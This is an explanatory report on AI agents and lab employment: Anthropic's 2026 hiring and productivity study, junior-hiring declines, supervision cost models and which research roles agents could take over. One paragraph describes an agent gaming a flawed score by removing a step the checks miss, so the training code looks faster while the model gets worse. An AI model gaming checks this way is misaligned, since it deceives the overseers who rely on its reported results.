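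Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both estimates come from informal polls and interviews. By Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold uplift would multiply the research pace by about 3.9. The measured speedup of 1.9 would need an uplift of only about 3.2, even if AI caused all of it. That measurement covers a year in which staff mostly had weaker models, so it doesn't disprove the newer estimate. But staff have overestimated their gains before, and the twelvefold figure is probably also too high.

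Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but didn't list which. He summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could speed up further. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

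### When a supervisor is no longer worth paying

An agent that leads a task can raise demand for supervisors by letting each one oversee more work per hour. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours directing each experiment and now needs only five because an agent leads. In a 40-hour week, the researcher can complete eight experiments instead of two. If each experiment is worth $10,000 after the cost of chips and agents, the researcher's weekly output rises from $20,000 to $80,000. The lab would gain by hiring more researchers, provided it had enough good ideas and chips.

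A lab with chips for only 80 experiments a week used to need 40 researchers and now needs ten to supervise its agents. It would have to run 320 experiments a week to keep all 40 busy. The supervisors' jobs therefore depend on whether the number of worthwhile experiments grows as fast as the time spent on each one falls. They can lose those jobs while agents are still at level 4. Even the ten who remain are worth paying only if their checking prevents expensive mistakes.

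For example, suppose a researcher takes two hours to check a result, which costs the lab $300 in salary. The agent is wrong one time in five, automated checks miss all of its errors, and the researcher catches half of them. The researcher then prevents a mistake in 10% of cases, so the check pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $3,000. It would be worth checking a change to a large training run, but not a throwaway plot. If the agent were wrong only once in 500 times, the researcher would prevent a mistake in 0.1% of cases, and a mistake would have to cost more than $300,000 to justify the check. A lab might still want a person to check its biggest training runs, but it would accept nearly everything else without human review.

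Better AI reviewers could make the researcher unnecessary sooner. If an AI reviewer caught every error the researcher would have caught, the researcher's check would be redundant, however often the agent was wrong. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments were not close to this, because they couldn't tell which of the reviewers' criticisms mattered most. Engineering is closer, since a test can often establish whether a program works.

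Supervisors are harder to replace when an agent's failures are unpredictable. If half of an agent's tasks need help and nobody can tell in advance which ones, someone has to stay available for all of them. Once a lab can predict which tasks are safe to leave alone, it can stop supervising those and assign its people to the others, even if the agent's average success rate hasn't changed.

The argument for the supervisor therefore stops working once a lab accepts an agent's result without anyone reading it, which would happen before level 5. A person may still choose the task, but Owen's interviews suggest choosing takes little time, so a few people could keep many agents busy. At level 5 the agents choose the tasks too, and running more of them takes more chips but no more people. OpenAI says its staff still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A lab might keep those decisions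 for people indefinitely, but it wouldn't need to hire many more people to make them if it ran ten times as many experiments.

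## Hiring, headcount and pay inside the labs

A lab that needs fewer supervisors can leave posts empty or fill them with more experienced people, so the effect should appear in hiring before layoffs. The most detailed evidence is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, an October 2026 study by Nathan Wilmers and colleagues. According to NDTV, Wilmers is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and his co-author Regina Catipon is a data scientist at Atlassian. Co-authors Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory are economists at Anthropic.

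They used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, Slack activity, interviewers' assessments of candidates, and interviews with 17 employees. They published totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results, as Park (2026) points out in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary.

### A smaller share of a larger staff

According to Park, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires between March 2025 and June 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. "Junior" here means the lower grades on Anthropic's scale. By June 2026, only 6% of the technical posts it advertised were junior. In non-technical departments, juniors stayed at about a quarter of both hires and staff.

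Some accounts read these shares as evidence of a shrinking workforce. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a drop in "headcount" from about 21% to 14%. But Anthropic tripled in size within a year, while the technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The table applies these figures to a company that starts with 100 people.

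| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 | 300 |
| Technical staff | 61 | 168 |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 |
| More senior technical staff | 48 | 144 |

The number of junior technical employees nearly doubled while the number of senior ones tripled. The number of juniors probably rose by more than that, because their share fell over 15 months but the company tripled in only 12. Promotions may also explain some of the fall in their share, since a promoted junior no longer counts as junior but still works at Anthropic.

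Promotions can't explain the fall in the junior share of new technical hires from 27% to 9%. At 9%, Anthropic would have to make three times as many technical hires to bring in the same number of juniors. It had 940 employees at the end of 2024, 3,000 in December 2025 according to Shibu (2025), *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, and 5,300 in September 2026. So it added people faster in 2026 than in 2025, but not three times as fast, and a smaller share of them were technical. Unless hiring in early 2025 was much slower than in the rest of that year, Anthropic now hires fewer juniors a month than it did then.

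Juniors at Anthropic may not be recent graduates. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* analyzed the résumés of 1,680 Anthropic engineers and found a median of 12.2 years' experience before they joined. Only 50 of them, or 3%, had less than three years. Nobody has verified these figures, and newcomers may be less likely to have a résumé online. Still, the gap between that 3% and the 14% graded as junior suggests that many of Anthropic's juniors have already worked elsewhere for several years.

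### Why managers hired fewer juniors

In January 2026, people in the core technical departments began to talk of needing fewer juniors. The teams that used Claude most had found they could leave more and more of the coding and debugging to it, and new models strengthened that impression. In Park's translation, one employee says that the gains were especially noticeable for performance engineers, who make software run faster, and that the kind of person the team was looking for changed practically overnight. By April, the engineering and research teams were giving less priority to hiring for the lower technical grades.

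In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired less because of AI. Most of the managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. The higher share among machine-learning managers doesn't fit the idea that AI replaces engineers and spares researchers, but many of the people they hire are probably research engineers, who write a lot of code.

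These answers are the study's most direct evidence of cause, because managers decide whom to hire. But managers can't observe how many people they would have hired without AI. The survey result is also compatible with a small effect. If the third of machine-learning managers who cut back each hired a fifth fewer people than they otherwise would have, and the rest changed nothing, AI reduced machine-learning hiring by about 7%.

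Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation skills. They used an automatic classifier to analyse the interview score cards of thousands of people hired since 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of assessments that mentioned the candidate's record with AI tools rose from about 5% to about 15% for technical roles, and from about 7% to about 28% for non-technical ones. The score cards cover only people who got the job, so they can't show whether Anthropic turned away juniors who would have passed in 2024 or simply received fewer applications from them.

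Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that experience is preferred because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude can now run them. On this account, AI complements senior researchers and replaces the juniors who used to assist them.

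The junior share could also have dropped without AI, because a company that is becoming rich and famous can attract senior people who would have turned it down two years earlier. The non-technical departments are some evidence against this explanation, since the junior share there stayed the same even though Anthropic presumably became more attractive to salespeople and accountants too. A chart reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* also shows that junior numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people put Claude to more complex uses. Anthropic's boom alone doesn't explain that difference, because all these jobs were in the same company, but Anthropic may have wanted more experienced people for the jobs with more complex uses anyway.

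### Agent hours, waiting and "meta-work"

Wilmers and colleagues present the fall in junior hiring alongside a rapid rise in agents' working hours. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents of all kinds together began working more hours than Anthropic's staff in March 2026. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, gives the date as May, which might refer only to agents that employees direct. The six-to-one ratio for August covers only employee-directed agents, and the ratio in the research organisation was 19 to one.

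Park explains that the study's agent hours include the time of every subagent, a helper that an agent can start for part of a job. One session that runs ten subagents for an hour adds at least ten hours. The study counts human hours as 40 a week per employee. A ratio of six is then 240 agent hours a week per employee, or about 1.4 agents running day and night. In research, the figure is 760 hours, or about 4.5 agents. If staff actually worked 60 hours a week, the company-wide ratio would be four.

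The ratio in OpenAI's research organisation in August was 3.1. Anthropic's researchers may really run six times as many agents, but some of the difference probably comes from how each company counts.

The agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues take this as a sign that human attention limits what agents produce, which would give labs a reason to hire more people. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein 2026) notes that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses few chips, so the idle time may cost very little. The 80% also depends on how people work. If the agents reply instantly, somebody who answers five open sessions in turn will leave each one waiting 80% of the time. Hiring more people would help only if the waiting tasks were worth at least their salaries.

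Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, interprets the study using 1980s research on automation, whose central idea was that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. At Anthropic, the new work is "meta-work", such as writing instructions that agents can reuse, planning for and reviewing other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. An automatic classifier labelled sessions from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and the share labelled as meta-work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

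Bot Mutiny reports the 22% as a share of employees' time, but Business Today describes it as a share of sessions with AI. For someone who spends ten hours of a 40-hour week in such sessions, 22% of them would be about 2.2 hours, or 5.5% of the week. The rise is too large to be sampling error in 2,000 summaries. However, a one-line summary may not show whether someone is planning a project or planning for an agent, so the classifier could be wrong in many cases.

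Another calculation of this kind is the estimate that non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents write. The study assumes three-quarters of a word for each token, the unit of text that a model produces, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, half a 40-hour week would cover 300,000 words, about the length of three novels. Nobody has to read all of that to do the job well, so the estimate is a better measure of how much agents write than of how much supervision they need.

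Meetings per employee at Anthropic rose 20% in a year, and 16% among technical staff, according to Inc. Russia. It also reports on an April staff survey in which 27% said that Claude had made them more productive and another 20% said that their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude. The 27% looks very low given that Anthropic's research staff had estimated a fourfold productivity gain a month earlier, but the survey may have asked an open question and counted what people happened to mention. One respondent described constant pressure to move fast and to use Claude for everything.

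### Engineers before and after they adopted agents

Output per person rose in all six jobs for which Financial Express gives figures, between December 2025 and May 2026.

| Job | What the study counts | Output per person, compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Code commits | 5.1 times |
| Data scientist | Data queries | 3.1 times |
| Legal staff | Contracts processed | 3.1 times |
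| Salesperson | Deals closed | 1.7 times |
| Recruiter | Hires | 1.4 times |
| Accounts payable staff | Invoices processed | 1.4 times |

Commits rose faster than lines of code. In the figures Kwa used, merged lines per contributor grew 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so each commit has probably become smaller, unless the two counts cover different people. The business figures have a different problem, because they also depend on demand for Claude. When demand is high, a salesperson will close more deals with or without an agent, and the lawyers and accountants will have more contracts and invoices to process.

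To isolate the effect of AI, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the period. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They then compared changes in code output, controlling for fixed differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in the same month. For example, if an adopter goes from 1,000 to 4,000 lines a month while a non-adopter goes from 2,000 to 2,500, the estimated effect of the agent is 3,000 − 500 = 2,500 lines a month.

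The amount of code rose sharply after adoption, which rules out some other explanations, such as a company-wide push before a product launch or the most prolific engineers adopting first. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt at random times, so a large new project could have prompted both the adoption and the extra code.

The 74 engineers who never had five or more agent sessions in a month probably also had unusual jobs, perhaps with little coding, since staff felt pressure to use Claude for everything. Their output may not match what the 192 would have produced without agents. Standard versions of the method can also understate a gain that keeps growing, because they partly compare later adopters with earlier ones.

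The two groups total 266 engineers, a small part of Anthropic's technical staff. A before-and-after comparison needs people who worked there before they used agents, which would exclude most of those who joined in the past year. The comparison is therefore evidence that existing engineers write more code with agents, but it doesn't measure how well a new junior engineer does with them. A manager would want to know that before deciding not to hire one.

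### Whether the agents' code was worse

The study also looked at code quality, because producing more code doesn't help a lab if someone has to fix it later. It compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month to the same part of the codebase. This is a good way to control for how careful the engineer is and how difficult the project is.

According to Park, Wilmers and colleagues looked for signs of poor quality by measuring how much code people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed while fixing bugs, and how often they explicitly reversed changes. They also counted places where the author had switched off an automatic style check, left a note to repair something later, or marked a test as unreliable. Agent-written and hand-written code did not differ in how often people deleted or reversed it.

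Engineers choose which jobs to give to agents. If they hand over the easier ones, agent code should survive more often than their own, and equal survival would mean that agent code was a little worse than human code for jobs of the same difficulty. By spring 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, so the code people still wrote by hand may have been unusually difficult. Faulty code can also survive 90 days because nobody has read it and noticed the fault.

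The check also can't detect a decline that affects both kinds of code. If engineers reviewed everything less carefully because they were busy with their agents, agent-written and hand-written code would get worse together and the difference would stay at zero. Comparing all code from 2026 with all code from 2024 would reveal such a decline, although the codebase has changed a great deal since 2024. For now, the result is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's agents don't write obviously defective code.

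### A booming company about to sell shares

Wilmers and colleagues argue that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers because it has rebuilt its work around AI. But the company is unusual in other ways that also affect employment.

In its fifth year, measured over the 12 months to April 2026, Anthropic earned two to four times as much per employee, adjusted for inflation, as Google did in 2003 or Meta in 2009, when those companies were the same age. The drop is in hiring per dollar of revenue, though Hale writes that hiring as a whole "has seemingly dropped" because of AI. Anthropic also has to pay for an enormous amount of computing power out of that revenue. A company that sells something expensive to run would have high revenue per employee even if its staff worked exactly as Google's did in 2003.

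Technical employees went from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff. The company gives two reasons: sales, finance and recruitment had to catch up with its growth, and non-technical staff can now build some software for themselves. Financial Express mentions a sales representative who built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours with an AI tool. Coding sessions among non-technical staff, presumably per person, rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. Staff might once have asked engineers for these tools, but engineers would probably never have got round to building most of them.

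Anthropic's administrative departments have stayed small while the company grew. Agents handle scheduling, email and the review of purchase requests, and one assistant who built such an agent said the team had moved past using Claude to augment entry-level administrative work. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic also keeps these departments small by outsourcing support requests, so headcount alone doesn't show how much work has gone to agents and how much to contractors.

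The stock-market listing could come as early as November, according to the Guardian. Bot Mutiny says researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that nobody has independently verified any of the figures. Its publisher discloses that it builds its site with Claude.

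Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing too much of the change to AI and too little to its own growth. It has less reason to misstate the 27% and 9% figures, which come from its own personnel records, so they are more trustworthy than the explanation for them. Anthropic also had reasons to keep quiet, since telling graduates that it has less use for them is bad publicity and invites regulation.

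Anthropic says it has an early warning system to identify jobs at risk and is moving employees into other roles. That may prevent layoffs, but according to NDTV, Wilmers and colleagues accept that these measures don't directly fix the slowdown in junior hiring. They call for government help with retraining and income. A company that triples in size has many vacancies for employees whose jobs disappear, and Wilmers and colleagues caution that other companies can't copy many of Anthropic's practices.

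### Hiring at the other labs

No comparable study covers staffing at the other labs, so the evidence on them comes from job openings and industry surveys. Epoch AI analysed the openings listed on the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Over a year, the share in sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the increase was in technical jobs helping clients use AI.

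The two companies changed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so Anthropic's business side probably grew mostly because the lab started selling to large companies. But OpenAI's staff also have powerful agents, so agents may have reduced the need for engineers at both companies. The comparison also suggests that some of the new demand for technical people is outside research. An engineer who used to build internal tools might now help a bank's software team get the lab's model to work with the bank's records.

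Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring. A company can fill ten jobs from one advertisement, leave an old one online, or hire a well-known researcher without advertising. Unadvertised hiring matters most for the senior people labs compete over, so advertisements probably make new hires look more junior than they are.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers work inside much larger companies, and the available hiring figures cover each company as a whole. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites a SignalFire report on 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019, while demand for experienced engineers held up. Neither Alphabet nor Meta announced a mass firing of junior engineers this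 year.

This matches what Anthropic reports about itself, but the cause is much less clear. The comparison starts in 2019, two years before GitHub previewed Copilot, so it also covers the pandemic hiring boom and the cuts that followed, when companies had plenty of reasons other than AI to stop recruiting graduates. SignalFire's figure also combines the few thousand people who build models with everyone who works on phones, shops and advertising. The number of juniors at Google DeepMind could have risen or fallen during a decline of that size at Alphabet.

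### Pay

Pay could help distinguish between these explanations. If AI makes senior researchers more valuable to a lab, the lab should want more of them and offer them more money. If AI only lets a few of them do the work of many, their pay could rise while their number fell, as happened to the accounting clerks in Autor and Thompson's study. If Anthropic were hiring more senior people only because more of them wanted to join, it wouldn't have to raise its offers.

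None of the main measures in the Anthropic study concerns pay. Clark's remark about the returns on intuition implies that experienced people should now earn more, and much of the argument that AI augments researchers depends on it. But even a clear rise in senior salaries wouldn't prove that AI tools caused it. Labs compete for the same small group of people, and a lab with more investor money can offer higher pay even if its researchers work as they did before.

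Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's listing documents, found that the Claude usage inside the company, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly employee costs. Claude costs Anthropic less than it charges customers, so the company isn't spending more on Claude than on its staff. But a customer who used Claude as heavily would pay more for it than Anthropic pays for its employees.

In Bot Mutiny, Wilmers and colleagues recommend that technology companies give workers shares, and they find it hard to imagine AI adoption that benefits workers without such a stake. If agents took over part of an engineer's job and bonuses shrank, shares could offset the loss, because the company's profits might grow and raise the shares' value. But shares go to people who already work there. Someone whom Anthropic would have hired in 2024 but doesn't hire in 2026 gets neither the salary nor the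 shares, and according to the study's evidence, most of the loss so far has fallen on people in that position.

### Young workers outside the labs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a similar pattern across the American economy, using monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

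The study controls for shocks to each firm, which a study of one company can't do, so the result doesn't come from firms that shrank or grew for their own reasons. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it, and it remained when the economists left out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. An August 2026 update by the same three economists put the gap at 19%.

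Employers adjusted mainly through the number of jobs and hardly through pay. If pay had fallen, some might have kept hiring juniors. But a lab that pays high salaries and is short of experienced people's time may not want even a junior on lower pay, because a senior colleague has to supervise them as well as the agents.

Only the payroll study counts juniors by age, so a 29-year-old with a doctorate may be junior at Anthropic but too old for the youngest group in the payroll data. The 2025 version of that study ends in September of that year, while Anthropic's junior postings fell most sharply after December. The national decline therefore began before the change that Anthropic's managers describe, when AI tools were weaker than the ones they credit. This makes it more plausible that AI contributed at Anthropic too, but causes that were already reducing junior hiring everywhere may also have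 contributed.

In July 2026, McCrory, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market as a whole. Fortune reported that he based this on 18 months of Anthropic's research and on figures such as June's 4.2% unemployment rate. His conclusion is compatible with the payroll study. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.3%, and many of those who lost work would find other jobs.

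Employers who use Claude describe the same kind of change as Anthropic does. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 client companies, who reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. The sample included only customers, so it probably missed firms that had tried AI and given up on it. Interviews can reveal a manager's decision not to advertise a job, which, unlike a layoff, usually leaves no trace in payroll records.

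## Which roles agents could take over first

AI has let Anthropic and the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied hire fewer people, and they have mostly cut back on junior hires. This fits a common prediction that agents will take over junior engineering before any other work in a lab. A less familiar argument is that agents will also take over parts of research early, because a computer can score many machine-learning experiments and agents can make far more attempts than people can.

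### The case for junior engineers first

The argument that agents could replace juniors first rests on the tasks juniors do, which are short, specified by somebody else, and usually checkable with a test. Agents are most reliable on work like that, so an experienced engineer can give it to them directly and no longer needs a junior. This is what Jack Clark meant by greater "returns on intuition". The Decoder reports that in the same interview, with the magazine Reason, he said the wider economy could go the same way, with growth far above trend alongside unemployment usually seen only in a recession.

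In Anthropic's account of its own careers, newcomers repair broken buttons and senior staff decide what to build. This supports the claim that junior tasks are short and well specified. But labs choose which tasks newcomers get, and they could give them open-ended goals sooner. Agents would then have replaced the junior role as it exists now without making junior people useless.

Tests can check whether a button works, but they often can't check whether research code is right. One of Owen's interviewees described asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and report back. If the attempt fails, the researcher has to decide whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. A junior engineer could explain what they had tried, though an agent's records may now provide the same information.

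Agents are probably most reliable on small, clear tasks, but their lead there is shrinking. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, so even a perfect record on easy tasks would have put it only 24 percentage points ahead on them, down from 74. Anthropic also says that its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Its engineers devise methods themselves once they have some experience, so agents are already doing work above the junior level.

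### What experience adds

The junior-first argument also assumes that experienced people are much better at directing agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude models read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A junior engineer with a well-specified task mostly makes execution decisions, so this division of labour fits the argument that agents could take over junior roles first.

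The models also rated each person on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed requests, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The scale measures how well someone understands the task, whatever their job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script has to enforce.

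A session was a "verified success" if a model judged that the person had got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests.

| Who directed Claude | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| People rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Software professionals, in sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
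| Other professions, in sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |

Understanding the problem mattered much more than a coding background. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software professionals, though Anthropic suspects managers may just be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. This puts engineers of any grade at risk if their main skill is writing code.

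The data are more encouraging for juniors who know their part of the system, because most of the benefit of expertise comes from moving from novice to intermediate. A junior could reach that level in the tools their team maintains after a few months. The data therefore support paying for competence, but give less support to Clark's claim that a lot of experience is worth much more than a little.

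Experts got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert request led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. But experts also attempt different tasks. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the person's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale brought 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, well below the raw ratios of 2.4 and 5.3.

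Experience mattered most when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

The main weakness of the study is that Claude models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. If a session goes badly, the person may look confused even if the fault was Claude's, which would create a link between expertise and success in the ratings. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. A typical session has about four exchanges, so the study can't measure the intuition Clark was talking about, which shows over months in the choice of experiments.

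### Juniors as keen users

Less experienced programmers gained most from code completion in the early trials, but the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study still hired fewer juniors. If juniors pick up new tools faster than their seniors, a lab might have a better reason to hire them, at least until the seniors catch up. Evidence that they do is thin. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that coding agents had produced on GitHub by August 2025. They called the 20% of developers with the largest share of their project's past work "core" and the rest "peripheral". Both groups used agents at similar rates, though some peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else.

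Peripheral developers were also more likely to merge an agent's work without running the project's automated checks. This suggests that being enthusiastic about agents doesn't make developers verify the agents' work, and a lab needs verification more than enthusiasm. However, peripheral developers aren't necessarily junior. A programmer with twenty years' experience who occasionally helps with a project would count as peripheral. The study also didn't measure how quickly anyone learned.

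### The case for research going early

Research scientists look safer than junior engineers because their work depends on judgement, but judgement arguably matters mainly because it reduces the number of experiments needed. If testing an idea takes almost no time or compute, an agent with poor taste can test fifty ideas to find one that works, where a researcher with good taste would need to test only five.

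Machine learning suits agents unusually well because many experiments produce a number, such as the speed of the training code or the accuracy of the model, and small ones finish quickly. Anthropic's agents beat human researchers at getting weak models to supervise stronger ones, a problem with a clear score. Anthropic argues in an essay that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how soon it gets the results.

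The labs also have a strong reason to automate research. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that coding agents became good first because companies focused on them, and that the real goal of every serious competitor is to automate AI research and development. On this view, the order in which agents take over roles depends on where labs put their effort as well as on how hard the work is.

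Whether agents can replace a researcher's judgement by trying more ideas depends on the cost of each attempt. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works and each takes ten hours of thought, or $1,500 of salary, while one in fifty of an agent's ideas works and each costs $20 to generate. In both cases, testing an idea adds the cost of an experiment.

| Cost of one experiment | Researcher's cost per success | Agent's cost per success |
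|---|---|---|
| $50 | $7,750 | $3,500 |
| $1,000 | $12,500 | $51,000 |
| $50,000 | $257,500 | $2,501,000 |

With these invented numbers, the agent is cheaper only when an experiment costs less than about $144. If its judgement improved so that one idea in ten worked, it would be cheaper up to $1,460. Better judgement therefore widens the range of research in which an agent can make up for its remaining errors with many cheap attempts.

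The salary comparison also assumes that a lab can buy as many experiments as it wants. When chips are scarce, an agent that needs fifty experiments takes computing power from other projects, whatever the agent costs. The shortage could also push labs towards research that needs less computing power, where plentiful agent labour would be worth more.

Testing more ideas also produces more false successes. Suppose every good idea passes the test and 1% of useless ones pass by luck. If agents test 1,000 ideas and 20 are good, about ten useless ones will also pass, so a third of the apparent successes will be false. A researcher who finds 20 good ideas by testing only 100 will have about one false success. The lab can repeat the promising experiments to weed out the false successes, but this uses more chips.

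Agents sometimes appear to succeed only because the score is flawed. An agent that has to make training code faster without failing a set of checks might remove a step that the checks don't cover, which improves the score but makes the model worse. A researcher who reads every change could notice this, but reading a thousand changes is impractical. The more a lab relies on agents making many attempts, the more it needs a score that measures what it wants, and a person usually has to design that score.

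Success in small experiments may not carry over to large ones either. Anthropic's method for supervising stronger models didn't fully carry over, and an agent that searches only at small scale will miss methods that work only in very large models. When a question has no score, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, more attempts can't easily make up for agents' poor judgement.

### Tests of research judgement

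Few tests measure research judgement directly. The closest is Anthropic's next-step test, in which Claude Mythos Preview often did better than researchers who had gone wrong but rarely better than those who had chosen well.

The test favours the tested model in one respect, because an untried idea can look better than it is. The Claude model that judged the suggestions could see the results of the researcher's choice, but it had to predict the results of the tested model's suggestion, which nobody had carried out. This bias should affect all the models similarly, so the improvement since Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence than Mythos Preview's score itself.

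In these sessions, somebody had also already picked the problem to investigate, such as why a training run kept crashing. Choosing the next step in such an investigation takes a different kind of judgement from deciding that a lab should spend a year on sparse attention. Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals, in both engineering and research. Its system card for Mythos Preview similarly described AI as speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

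Anthropic considers two possibilities for the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. More data and computing power may be unable to produce it, or it may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which models failed at for a time and then learned. Rising results on the next-step test slightly favour the second possibility, though improving from bad to competent doesn't show that a model can become great.

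### Two jobs, task by task

We can compare the two arguments by looking at a junior engineer's job and a research scientist's. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose the engineer has to fix a dashboard that shows the wrong results when two training runs have the same name, and the scientist is working on the sparse-attention project.

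| Category | Junior engineer | Research scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | A senior colleague picks the bug | Picks the question |
| Design | Reproduces the fault and chooses a fix | Chooses the model, the comparison and the score |
| Build | Writes the fix and a test for it | Writes the new attention code |
| Run | Runs the tests and releases the fix | Starts the runs and watches them |
| Analyze | Checks that the dashboard is right | Works out why the new version scored badly |
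| Communicate | Tells the colleague it's done | Argues for a bigger run |

In the engineer's case, a senior colleague has already made the decision, and an agent can reproduce the fault, write the fix and run the tests. The senior colleague can check the dashboard in a minute, so nobody needs to report that the fix works. This leaves the junior engineer with almost nothing to do that the senior isn't already doing.

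A cost comparison supports the same conclusion. Suppose a senior engineer could fix a bug in three hours at $150 an hour, or $450. A junior takes four hours at $75 an hour, and the senior spends half an hour explaining and reviewing, for a total of $375. An agent takes 25 minutes of the senior's time, or $62.50, but if it fails, the senior has to do the work. If it fails in a fraction *p* of cases and its computing costs are negligible, the average cost is 62.50 + 450 × *p* dollars. The agent is cheaper than the junior unless it fails more than 69% of the time. At a failure rate of 24%, the rate Anthropic reports for its most open-ended tasks, the agent would cost about $170 on average.

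This assumes the senior notices every failure. If an unnoticed fault eventually costs the lab $5,000, each extra percentage point of such faults adds $50 to the average cost. The agent would lose its advantage if its rate of hidden faults were about four points higher than the junior's. Wilmers and colleagues' comparison of agent-written and handwritten code can't rule out such a gap, because it would also miss hidden faults. Where these faults are expensive, as in the code that trains a large model, a lab has more reason to keep a person on the job.

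The scientist loses tasks too. Writing the new attention code takes much of the project's time, and an agent can do it. Agents can also replace some of the design work. Instead of guessing which of forty variants is best, the scientist could have agents test them all on a small model. At $50 per test, that costs $2,000, about what the scientist earns in 13 hours.

But the scientist still has to decide whether sparse attention is a better use of chips than another idea, and whether a poor score at small scale is reason enough to drop it. At $50,000 per larger run, testing all forty variants would cost $2 million, so somebody has to pick one or two. The lab still needs scientists to make these choices, but it might need fewer of them, since a scientist who used to run one such project could perhaps run three.

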